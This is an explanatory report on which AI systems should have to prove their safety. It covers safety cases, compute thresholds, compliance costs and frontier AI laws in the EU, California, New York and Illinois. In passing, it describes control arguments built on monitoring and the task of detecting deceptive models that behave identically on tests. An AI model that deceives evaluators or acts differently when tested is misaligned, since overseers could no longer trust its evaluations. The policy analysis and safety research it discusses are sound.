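# Which AI systems must be shown to be safe: the scope of safety-case rules and of general risk frameworks

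## What affirmative safety asks for, and of whom

Affirmative safety is the principle that the developer of an AI system must show that its risks are below a set level, and that a lack of evidence of danger is not enough. The developer normally does this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Nuclear regulators and engineers have used safety cases for decades. The idea is newer in AI, and its proponents want it only for advanced, high-risk systems. General risk frameworks, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also cover small models and low-risk uses. A scope rule is the test that decides which systems or companies owe a duty. It can be over-inclusive (covering systems that pose little risk) or under-inclusive (leaving out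 high-risk systems).

### The safety case and the burden of proof

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is weak. Suppose that testers spend two months trying to get a model to help with a dangerous pathogen, and fail. If the regulator must prove that the model is dangerous, the model goes on sale, because the failed attempts don't prove that. If the developer must prove that the model is safe, the failed attempts are not enough. The developer must also explain why these testers would have found the ability if it existed, and why no customer with more time will find it later.

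Responsible scaling policies are voluntary commitments under which AI companies test their models for dangerous capabilities and manage the risks they find. Miotti (2025) criticized them in *Taking control*, a set of proposals addressed to the UK AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Miotti's first objection was that these policies treat a frontier model as "safe until proven otherwise" and leave auditors to prove that it is unsafe. Miotti wanted companies to bear the burden of proof instead, but only those training systems with more than a certain amount of compute.

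In older industries, the developer's explanation takes the form of a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the safety case's formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The car industry, healthcare and high-rise building safety have since adopted it. The standard definition ties the argument to "a given application in a given operating environment", so an argument that an AI model is safe behind a company's monitored interface does not carry over to the same model once anyone can download it.

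Much later work on AI builds on the template in *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024). The developer first describes the setting and everything it wants to deploy, including the models, the ordinary software around them and the people who review flagged outputs. It then breaks the vague claim that the system "won't cause a catastrophe" into concrete outcomes to rule out, such as the model's trained parameters leaving the server. Next, it justifies each of its assumptions about the setting, such as that customers will keep to the terms of service. It then divides the system into subsystems, such as an AI agent plus the classifier that monitors its outputs, and estimates what each could do alone and what they could do by interacting. The result is a probability of catastrophe over a fixed period of deployment, which must fall below a threshold; *Safety Cases* uses 0.1% as an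 example. A regulator or an industry committee judges the case, and must judge it again if the developer wants to extend the period.

Developers can make four kinds of argument within this structure. An inability argument is that the system is too weak to cause the harm in any realistic setting. To make one, a red team (testers who play the attacker) lists ways of causing the harm and designs tasks that any of those ways would require. The developer then trains the model to do the tasks and shows that it still fails. The weakest part of this argument is the red team, which must be roughly as inventive as the users and AI systems it stands in for. A control argument relies on monitoring and restrictions to prevent harm from a system that might be strong enough to cause it. A trustworthiness argument is that the system could cause the harm but reliably won't. A deference argument relies on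 the judgment of AI advisers that have themselves earned trust.

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through these arguments in order as models improved, and that move is under way. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) concludes that inability arguments will likely stop working for the most capable frontier systems. Developers can therefore use the easiest argument mainly for weak systems, and need arguments that still depend on open research problems for the strongest ones.

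Safety engineers object to how safety cases are used in AI. In safety engineering, a safety case starts at the design stage and stays in use until the system is retired. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions made throughout its development, with testing as one step among many. Feakins and colleagues find that AI developers and researchers mostly write their safety cases for the moment of release, so that a model counts as safe because the developer could not find anything wrong with it. They warn of "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision already made. The criticism is serious because a case built only from failed attempts to find danger comes close to relying on the absence of evidence of danger, which affirmative safety was supposed to rule out.

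### What the regulator sets and what the developer brings

In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) divide the work between the regulator and the developer. The regulator names categories of risk and sets a threshold for each, the highest probability it will accept. Their illustrative table has eight categories. The example threshold is 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons that lead to a major global security risk. It is 1 in 10,000 for AI-enabled bias that causes widespread, significant increases in discrimination in hiring, policing or other sectors, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock from automation.

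These numbers are only illustrations, and they would need much more work before a regulator could use them. The table gives no unit, and a chance of 1 in 100,000 per model per year is a very different demand from 1 in 100,000 for a whole company over its lifetime. The nuclear figure that Wasil and colleagues cite does have a unit, since a reactor design must show an expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. The order of magnitude isn't settled either. The 0.1% in *Safety Cases* is a hundred times looser than the biological-weapons threshold, even though the two papers appeared in the same year and share two authors.

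The developer then has to show that it stays under each threshold, with technical and operational evidence. The technical side comes in three kinds:

- Behavioural evidence concerns what the model puts out. In a "sandwiching" experiment, for instance, a novice helps to train the model on a task and an expert then checks whether it learned the task or only learned to please the novice.
- Cognitive evidence concerns what goes on inside the model. A developer might have to pick out the deceptive models from a group of 100 that all behave identically on the test inputs, using only tools that read their internal workings.
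- Developmental evidence concerns how the model came about, ideally with mathematical proof that the training process or the code has certain safe properties.

On the operational side, the developer might have to show that thieves are unlikely to get the model's parameters, that its staff take safety seriously, and that it can detect an emergency and withdraw a model quickly. International teams already assess whether staff at nuclear plants take safety seriously, using interviews, surveys and site visits.

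Wasil and colleagues acknowledged that little of this existed in 2024. Models were highly vulnerable to adversarial attack, no interpretability research had yet produced a finding that could meaningfully strengthen an affirmative case, and formal guarantees for frontier systems were rare. A demand that nobody can meet is in effect a ban until someone can meet it. Some proponents accept this openly. Miotti, who argued that the necessary safeguards did not exist, also proposed to prohibit training above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, the count of arithmetic steps used to train a model) outside a single international institution. For anyone who does not want a ban, it therefore matters greatly which systems the demand covers.

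### Which systems count as high-risk

In a footnote on terminology, Wasil and colleagues limit their proposal to "highly capable AI systems that present societal-scale risks", meaning risks of harm to a whole society, such as mass casualties. They use "advanced AI", "high-consequence AI" and "high-risk AI systems" more or less interchangeably for these systems. The class includes powerful general-purpose systems, certain frontier models, and the "dual-use foundation models" of President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked. The order's definition included models that make it substantially easier to design or acquire chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

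At the end, the paper again limits the affirmative approach to high-risk, advanced systems and compares it with NIST's framework. That framework is voluntary, sets no acceptable level of risk, and applies to "many different types of AI systems, including smaller models and lower-impact systems".

The paper gives no test that an official could use to decide which systems need a safety case. It limits the requirement to systems that present societal-scale risks, but much of the purpose of a safety case is to determine whether a system presents such risks. Someone has to classify the model before any case exists. If the regulator must first show that the model is dangerous, the burden of proof returns to the regulator. If every developer must show that its model is harmless enough to be exempt, then every developer has to make a short safety case, and the requirement is no longer limited to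 risky systems. Scope rules based on compute, company size or field of use avoid this problem by using something easier to measure than risk, but they are less accurate.

The term "high-risk" is also confusing because it has a different meaning in law. The EU AI Act classifies systems as high-risk by their field of use, such as hiring or medical devices, however simple the software. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* draws the same contrast within the United States, noting that Colorado's AI Act covers "high-risk artificial intelligence systems" and their deployment, while California's frontier law mainly concerns the development of frontier models. A simple program that ranks job applicants is high-risk by use but poses no societal-scale risk in the usual sense, while a chatbot that could guide someone through making a pathogen may pose such a risk without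 being high-risk by use. *Affirmative safety* is itself not quite consistent, since its conclusion refers to high-risk systems in "sensitive domains", which is closer to the European usage than to its own footnote.

Three more terms sort systems by what they are. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. In 2025 the chairs who drafted the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the code of practice for the EU AI Act, named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market. Newer models have since overtaken all three, so a model can drop out of this class without changing. A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks and go into many products, whether or not it is at the frontier. A small chat model that runs on a laptop is one example. A lower-impact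 system causes limited harm each time it fails, as when a spam filter hides an invoice, though the harm from many such failures can add up.

One product can fall into two classes at once. A recruitment service built on a frontier model is high-risk by use, and the model inside it may also pose societal-scale risk. The service and the model come from different companies, and one company's safety case may not help the other. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* points out that the customer buys the model without the monitoring that the developer's safety argument relied on. It proposes that developers supply a component safety case, which states the conditions of use and what the buyer must do to keep the safety claim true. Makers of railway and automotive parts already work to standards of this kind.

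### A ladder of demands

Rules differ in how much they demand as well as in whom they cover. From the least demanding to the most:

1. Publish a plan. The developer describes in public how it manages risk.
2. Assess yourself. The developer tests its own models against its own criteria and discloses the results.
3. Justify the risk to an authority. The developer sends an official body its reasons for thinking the risk acceptable.
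4. Obtain approval first. The developer may not go ahead until the authority has accepted the case.

Like nuclear licensing, affirmative safety in substance requires approval in advance, and the regulator sets the thresholds. Most frontier AI laws in force are less demanding and are not full safety-case regimes.

*California SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a plan and assess themselves, and lets them define the danger thresholds in their own plans. Legislative staff called this approach "very light-touch" in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), and noted that the bill prescribes no particular standards for what developers disclose. The first version of New York's bill was stricter and prohibited deployments that pose critical harm risks, according to the summary of *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). The legislature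 has since replaced that version, and the final text on the New York State Senate site gives the intent as "to create more transparency". The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

Illinois's AI safety law adds a yearly audit of compliance by an independent third party, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* describes the audit as a check on whether the developer follows its own safety framework, so a company with a poor plan could pass by following it faithfully. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026) therefore overstates the law when it describes it as forcing the largest AI companies to "prove their systems are safe" before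 release. The audit is still a real step, because the earlier laws rely on what developers report about themselves, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) observes. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits begin a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

The EU comes closest to requiring a safety case. Its code of practice is a voluntary way for companies to meet binding duties on the most advanced general-purpose models. A company that signs it may proceed with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable with a safety margin. It must justify that finding in detail to the EU's AI Office and describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that this goes far beyond current industry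 practice. The code still falls short of a full safety case because the company sets its own acceptance criteria, which Wasil and colleagues would have the regulator set, and because the company can release the model without waiting for approval. Its report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but the AI Office may let a company acting in good faith deliver the full version up to 15 business days late if it submits an interim report with the justification without delay.

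*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that lawmakers should begin by requiring transparency, because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. This is a good argument against detailed technical standards but a weaker one against safety cases, because a regulator that sets only the acceptable level of risk leaves the developer free to choose how to show that it has met it. The harder objection to safety cases is that the evidence may not exist, or that the regulator may lack the staff to judge it.

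### Six systems for testing a scope rule

Six hypothetical systems show where scope rules come apart.

| | System | Training compute | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Leading closed model | Above 10^26 FLOP | Frontier, general-purpose |
| B | Model as capable as A | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | Frontier, general-purpose |
| C | Start-up's small open-weight model, distilled from A | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | General-purpose, low compute |
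| D | Protein-design model | 2 × 10^24 FLOP | Specialised |
| E | CV-screening tool | Small | High-risk by use |
| F | Spam filter | Small | Lower-impact |

Wasil and colleagues' proposal clearly covers A. It also covers B, which can do the same things but was trained with less compute. It is harder to say whether it covers C, an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. The start-up distilled C from A, meaning that it trained C on A's outputs, which transfers capability with much less compute. How much of A's dangerous ability C acquired has to be tested, and the start-up may have neither the money nor the staff to do that.

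D cannot do general work, so it fits awkwardly in a class that the authors describe mainly through general-purpose and frontier models. But a tool that designs proteins might help someone design a toxin, and biological weapons have one of the strictest thresholds in their table. E falls outside the proposal, even though widespread discrimination in hiring is one of the eight risk categories, and a screening tool that half of all large employers use could contribute to it more directly than A does. F is outside on any reading, and any effort that a rule requires for it is almost entirely wasted.

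## Why limit the demand to the most dangerous systems

The argument for a narrow scope has four premises: only a few systems could cause the worst harms, a full safety case is expensive, few people are qualified to review one, and fixed costs are hardest for small developers to bear. If all four are true, a regulator that demands a safety case from every developer will spend most of its time on low-risk systems such as spam filters.

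The argument is based on proportionality. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call regulation proportionate when the obligations match the risk and companies have the resources to comply. In one of their examples, US banking law treats banks with $250 billion or more in assets as "systemically important", and the Federal Reserve supervises them more closely than small banks.

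### When a safety case is worth its cost

A simple cost-benefit rule makes this more precise. Demand a safety case when

p × H × r > c + d

Here p is the yearly probability of the harm, H is its size in money, r is the share of the risk that the duty removes, c is the developer's cost and d is the cost of review and delay. The left side is the harm that the duty prevents in an average year, so the costs on the right side should be yearly too.

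Suppose, using invented numbers, that the CV-screening tool has a 10% chance each year of wrongly rejecting enough people to do $5 million of harm, and that a safety case would remove a fifth of that risk. Requiring the case would then prevent 0.1 × $5 million × 0.2 = $100,000 of expected harm a year. A full case costing $400,000 a year would fail the test. A short form costing $50,000 a year would pass if it also removed a fifth of the risk, but would only break even if it removed a tenth. If the full case instead cost $400,000 once and stayed valid for five years, it would average $80,000 a year and would pass if upkeep cost less than $20,000 a year.

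A frontier model, again with invented numbers, could cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the equivalent of 100,000 deaths at $10 million each. The duty again removes a fifth of the risk. The developer spends $10 million a year on the safety case, and review and delay cost another $40 million.

| Guess at p, per year | Harm prevented per year | Result at a cost of $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $2 billion | Passes 40 times over |
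| 1 in 1,000 | $200 million | Passes 4 times over |
| 1 in 10,000 | $20 million | Fails |
| 1 in 100,000 | $2 million | Fails |

The break-even probability is 1 in 4,000. There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate p, so two careful people can easily disagree about whether it is above or below that figure. The delay is also a guess. If the review caused a three-month delay to a model worth $2 billion a year to its users and developer, d would rise by $500 million and the break-even probability would rise to about 1 in 360.

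Supporters of the duty can reply that one of the two possible mistakes is much larger than the other. Demanding a case when p is really 1 in 100,000 wastes $48 million a year, while failing to demand one when p is really 1 in 100 loses almost $2 billion. A regulator who gives even a 3% chance to the most pessimistic guess in the table should therefore demand the case, since 3% of $2 billion is more than $50 million. This reply is good only if there is some limit on the guesses, because otherwise anyone could justify any duty by imagining a large enough disaster. The pessimist needs some evidence for the 1 in 100, such as tests in which the model helped novices with a step they usually fail.

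The rule also measures the losses from over-inclusion and under-inclusion. Covering the spam filter wastes c + d, less the tiny amount of harm the safety case prevents. Leaving out a dangerous model loses p × H × r, less the money saved. Any simple threshold will produce both errors because, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, most risks vary continuously while a threshold draws a sharp line. Lawmakers probably hear more about over-inclusion, because a company knows at once that it is paying for a pointless document, while under-inclusion has no victims until something goes wrong.

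Some people object to weighing safety against money at all. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act took roughly this position for high-risk systems, since it required developers to reduce risks "as far as possible" and did not mention cost. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, examined how the same phrase had worked for medical devices. In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that let manufacturers take costs into account, and the European version later ruled out "economic considerations". The bodies that certify devices then reported that they no longer knew where a manufacturer could stop reducing risk. Some consultants told their clients to keep the economic analysis in a separate document, so manufacturers still weighed costs but the regulator could no longer see how. Fraser and Bello y Villarino concluded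 that the law should require reasonable risk reduction, with the costs and benefits stated openly.

Affirmative safety falls between these positions. It sets risk thresholds regardless of what they cost to meet, so cost can determine who must make a safety case but not how safe the system must be.

### Do a few systems cause the worst harms?

Few developers are at the frontier, though the number is growing. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, counts 12 developers whose models have probably passed 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the EU's stricter duties for general-purpose models begin. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) counted only two private companies above that level in December 2023, one of them unconfirmed. The class of systems that are high-risk because of how they are used is much larger. The European Commission's *Executive Summary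 of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) estimated that it would include 5% to 15% of all AI applications.

Some small, specialised or distilled models may also be dangerous, so a count of the biggest models doesn't establish that the worst harms come only from them. A regulator can't tell which of these other models are dangerous without examining them, a circularity that *Affirmative safety* leaves open. The usual answer is to screen first. An easy measurement picks out the systems that deserve a closer look, and only those need a full safety case. Bommasani and colleagues recommend using training compute, if at all, as "an initial filter".

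Whether screening is worth its cost depends on how often the test misses a dangerous model. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 developers release small models, and that a full case would prevent $20 million of harm a year for exactly one of them. Full cases for every model, at $400,000 each, would cost $400 million. Testing every model at $10,000 each would cost $10 million, and if 20 models then needed a full case, the total would be $18 million. That is worth paying if the test always catches the dangerous model. If the test misses it half the time, the expected benefit drops to $10 million, and screening is worse than doing nothing, though still far cheaper than 1,000 full cases.

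Someone also has to decide which systems the rule covers. Bommasani and colleagues warn, from New York's experience with an earlier AI rule, that "widespread null compliance" can follow when companies make that decision for themselves. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, but it can test capabilities only once the model exists, and it learns how widely people use the model only after release. Both come too late for a rule based on them to require care over the training data.

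A different objection is that many small harms add up. In their November 2024 draft of *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Raman, Madkour and colleagues covered only dangerous capabilities that someone might misuse. After workshops with outside experts, they added discrimination and economic disruption, because they had come to think that the most probable insidious risks would come from the cumulative effect of many systems in critical areas such as employment.

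The $5 million of harm from the CV-screening tool could be for just one employer. If 200 employers use the same tool and each faces the same risk, the duty prevents $20 million of harm a year, far more than the $400,000 that a single case costs the vendor. The result therefore depends on whether the regulator counts harm by customer or by product. It should count by product, since the vendor writes the case once for all its customers. A tool with one customer and a tool with 200 may then deserve different treatment even if the software is identical.

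Defenders of a narrow scope can accept that small harms add up and still deny that a safety case is the right remedy. Small harms leave a record, so regulators can learn from complaints, lawsuits and audits, and can order a fix and compensation. None of this works after a pandemic. Bommasani and colleagues favour compulsory incident reports partly because they burden a company only when something has happened. Dealing with harms afterwards works well for a chatbot that gives customers the wrong refund, but badly for hiring, because a rejected applicant seldom learns that software made the decision, let alone that it rejected similar people elsewhere.

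### What compliance costs

Most published cost figures are for systems classed as high-risk because of their use, and they differ by a factor of about 30. In its 2021 assessment, the European Commission put the cost of compliance at up to 4–5% of investment in high-risk AI, with another 2–5% for verification. It expected one-off costs per application of €6,000–7,000 for compliance and €3,000–7,500 for verification. *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, a 2021 press release by Mueller from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, put the cost to a typical small or mid-sized company at up to €400,000.

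Both sides drew on the same study, which CEPS, a Brussels think tank, had led for the Commission. The study estimated that compliance could add 17% to development costs. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) explained that the 17% applies only to a company that does not yet meet any of the requirements. CEPS had also assumed that the duties would cover only 10% of AI systems. It suspected that Mueller had reached the €31 billion by applying the 17% to all AI investment.

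The €400,000 figure has a better basis. It is probably the sum of two CEPS figures, €330,000 to set up a quality management system (a company's documented procedures for designing, testing and changing its products) and €71,400 for a year's upkeep. CEPS's lower estimate for the set-up was €193,000. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff left this cost out because most companies making AI systems already had such a system, while Mueller included it. Which approach is right for a given company depends on whether it already has one. A medical-device maker with established procedures might pay €10,000–15,000 for its next AI product, while a start-up without them could pay several hundred thousand for its first.

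*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives reasons to expect higher totals than the Commission's. It notes that the Commission called its 6–10% estimate a "theoretical maximum", but that the estimate covers only high-risk systems and leaves out what other companies spend on transparency duties and voluntary codes.

Later industry figures are higher still. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion piece that argues for delay, puts the cost for a company of 50 people at €320,000–600,000 at the start and up to €150,000 a year. SoftwareSeni's *What EU AI Act Compliance Actually Costs an SMB* attributes very similar figures, €319,000 and €150,000 a year, to a joint industry statement, so they come from companies with an interest in lighter rules. All of these numbers are forecasts, because the high-risk duties do not start until 2 December 2027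 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to AiActs' *Instant EU AI Act Compliance Tool*.

There is less evidence for frontier developers, but it suggests a much lighter burden. The Future Society, which wanted binding rules for these models, estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's version, the strictest then under negotiation. It assumed five extra staff for three months at San Francisco salaries, an outside evaluation, technical documentation and a quality management system. These items add up to about €820,000 for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP (1.34% of the investment needed to build it) and €1.4 million for one trained with 10^26 FLOP (0.07%).

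The percentages look a little too low. The Future Society included the full price of the chips in the investment, although a company can reuse them for its next model. It also excluded the testing that developers already did and the cost of delay. But even at ten times the estimate, compliance for the largest model would cost only 0.7% of the investment.

No comparable public estimate seems to exist for the EU code of practice, California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. Brundage, in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, judged the draft code's most intensive requirements mostly feasible for big companies. According to a comparison of the laws by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, SB 53's stricter tier covers only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and €1.4 million is around 0.3% of that. Nagrath argues that the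 AI Act burdens American companies unfairly, but the figures in that argument are for fines and are little help in estimating the cost of compliance. The fines can reach 7% of worldwide turnover, which for Microsoft would include revenue from many products unrelated to AI.

None of these estimates covers a full safety case of the kind that Wasil and colleagues proposed. Where no method can yet produce the evidence, c has no upper limit. All compliance-cost estimates deserve some suspicion. *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S* calls them "notoriously unreliable" and describes an experiment in which ChatGPT, Claude and Grok played compliance officers at companies facing new rules. The models consistently predicted much higher costs, but their predictions are hardly more reliable.

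High costs can also lower r, the share of the risk that the duty removes. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), which repeats the €400,000 and 17% figures as upper estimates, argues that such costs give companies a reason to follow the letter of the AI Act while avoiding as many of its requirements as they can. A company that redesigns its product to fall just outside the rule spends money without reducing the risk.

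### Small developers and fixed costs

The premise about small developers is the best supported of the four. A quality management system costs about the same for a company with 50 employees as for one with 5,000, and the European Commission accepted that small companies would bear similar costs to large ones. The Future Society's figures put compliance at about 19 times as large a share of the investment in the smallest model as in the largest. KIBV (2026), a German AI industry association, quotes a mid-sized industrial AI company that spent "enormous resources in personnel and external consultancy" without improving its product. A small legal-technology company told KIBV that it faced about a thousand pages of rules, more than it could study properly. KIBV chose these examples to support its case for lighter rules, but they are consistent with the cost figures.

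To show the size of the problem, KIBV also cites the savings the Commission expects from simplifying the rules, about €5 billion by 2029. That figure overstates the burden of AI rules. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) gives it as the total for a package that also covers cookies, data protection and the reporting of security incidents. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) criticizes the package's savings estimates as one-sided, because other effects could outweigh the savings.

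The premise doesn't justify exempting small companies, however well supported it is. The Commission decided against an exemption in 2021 because software scales so easily that a small company can affect millions of people. A high fixed cost is a reason to make compliance cheaper for small companies, with templates, advice or shorter documents. The Commission later proposed something like this. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, smaller providers of high-risk systems would still need risk management and a quality management system, but could submit less documentation.

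### Scarce reviewers and present harms

A safety case is of little use unless someone qualified reviews it carefully, so the number of reviewers limits how many systems can be covered. In 2021 the Commission expected each member state to need between 1 and 25 full-time staff to supervise the AI Act. In 2025 it estimated that supervising certain AI systems would take 55 people in a central EU team, or at least 117 if the work were divided among the member states, since every country would need its own expert. If reviewing a full safety case took two people a full year (an invented figure), a team of 55 could handle 27 cases a year. That would be enough for 12 frontier developers each releasing two models a year. It would be far too few for thousands of hiring tools and medical devices, and reviewers with that many cases would start to approve them unread.

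Pay is one reason for the shortage. The Commission estimated that its extra technical staff would cost €60,000 a year each. In 2023, The Future Society based its estimate for the same sort of expertise on an Anthropic job advertisement for a red-team researcher at about €425,000. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, conclude that the EU code's success will depend on the political will and institutional capacity to enforce it.

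Scarcity strengthens both the argument for a narrow scope and the main objection to it, that attention to frontier risks distracts from harms AI is already causing. Gina Helfrich raised this objection to the term "frontier AI" in 2024. Raman and colleagues later warned that a focus on the misuse of advanced capabilities, some of them futuristic, sidelines the hazards of current models, especially when those models are combined with smaller specialised tools. They recommend affirmative safety but want it to cover more kinds of harm.

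An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, goes further and criticizes the safety case's starting point. Inability arguments begin with what a model can do and work forward to a possible harm. The essay proposes beginning with the harm and looking for every place where someone could prevent it. It draws a comparison with Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people in 2005. Afterwards the authorities built a $14.5 billion flood control system, although run-down public services had also contributed to the deaths. For AI, the essay proposes that companies using a system assess the risks of their particular use.

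This argument is more convincing for some harms than for others. An employer knows which jobs it is filling and whom its software turns down, so it can find problems that the model's developer would never see. With a pathogen, there may be no responsible user to assess the risk. Once a model that can help build one is free to download, the developer has lost its best chance to prevent the harm.

Defenders of a narrow scope also reply that one law doesn't prevent another. The EU regulates frontier models and hiring software in the same act, and US states have passed laws of both kinds. The EU's duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, while its duties on high-risk uses have been delayed to 2027 and 2028. This doesn't show that work on frontier models held up the other rules, because the Commission's stated reason for the delay was that applying them on time might be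 unworkable or extremely costly.

The reply is still in tension with the premise that reviewers are scarce. If the same few experts must check both frontier models and hiring tools, checking one leaves less time for the other, and the critics are right to worry. If the work needs different experts, the worry mostly disappears, but so does part of the reason for leaving hiring tools out. The two groups of experts probably overlap in part, since testing a model for help with pathogens and auditing a hiring tool for bias take different skills but both need people who understand machine learning. Governments could also hire more of these people. The Commission put the cost of 62 extra technical staff at €3.7 million a year, and even at Anthropic's advertised salary they would cost about €26 million.

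## Drawing the line by training compute

Most frontier AI laws screen models by training compute, because models trained with more compute have usually been more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. This pattern has many exceptions, which by the end of 2026 included some of the most capable models in the world.

### How to count it

The usual estimate is

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations training performs per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards through the network to find out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

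Many recent models switch on only some of their parameters for each token, so N should count only the active ones. A model with 100 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

That is just under the EU's threshold of 10^25. Training on another 1.7 trillion tokens would put the model over it. To reach California's threshold of 10^26, the developer would need about 167 trillion tokens in total, or a much larger model.

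An auditor can check the estimate by counting chips. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10,000 chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in 29 days, for about $14 million. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would cost about $140 million. At these assumed prices, a university laboratory is unlikely to cross either line by accident, but a well-funded start-up could cross the lower one.

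The formula works less well for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that score well. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and learning from it takes another six. If the model in the example generated and learned from 2 trillion tokens at this stage, it would use another 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, bringing the total to 1.06 × 10^25 and putting it over the EU line. If it learned from only a tenth of the tokens it generated, a developer who counted only that tenth would miss about three quarters of the compute at this stage.

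Training compute doesn't include the compute that customers use when they run the model. Two models can therefore have the same training compute even if only one of them performs much better when given an hour to work on a problem.

### The lines in law

| Training compute | Where | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | EU | An indication that the model is general-purpose. Its provider must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. |
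| 10^25 FLOP | EU | A presumption of systemic risk. The provider must also test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. |
| 10^26 FLOP | California, and the New York and Illinois laws modelled on California's | The model counts as a frontier model. Its developer owes public disclosures and incident reports. |

The two EU lines differ in legal force. The lower one comes from the European Commission's guidelines and is only indicative. It applies to models that generate text, speech, images or video. A model above it is still not general-purpose if it can do only one narrow task, such as transcribing speech. The higher line is in the AI Act. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching that line, or of learning that it will. The company can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk.

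California's SB 53 defines frontier models directly, without a rebuttable presumption. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier model is a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts when it releases a frontier model, including the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. They must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

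Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new frontier model. They must send the state a confidential summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million while the bill was before the legislature, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

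Ziosi (2026) explains the reasoning behind this design in *Trust but Verify*. AI companies have most of the technical knowledge, so the state trusts them to manage risks and disclose their evidence, and gives public bodies the means to check that evidence. The evidence should then help legislators write better laws. The compute line therefore determines both which developers have to do the paperwork and which models the state gets evidence about.

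SB 53 and the EU both count later training toward the compute total. Under SB 53, this includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The EU also counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data.

The Commission's guidelines and SB 53 differ when one company modifies another's model. Under the guidelines, the modifying company takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, that is more than 10^26 FLOP, which hardly any customer could afford. SB 53 is less clear. A start-up that fine-tunes someone else's 3 × 10^26 FLOP model has arguably made a frontier model, because the total includes the original run. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to pass the line, and the start-up used very little.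 Exempting the start-up is probably the better reading, since the legislature declared that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

### The argument in 2024

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known case for compute in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, so the duty can begin before the model exists. Measuring compute costs almost nothing, and outsiders can check the figure against a cloud provider's records. The threshold is hard to evade because a developer who cuts compute to stay under it normally ends up with a weaker model. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold exempts small firms without the rules having to define them.

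Like Bommasani and colleagues, Heim and Koessler wanted to use compute only as a first filter, and to use other evidence, such as capability tests, to decide what safeguards a model needs. They did not claim that compute measures risk.

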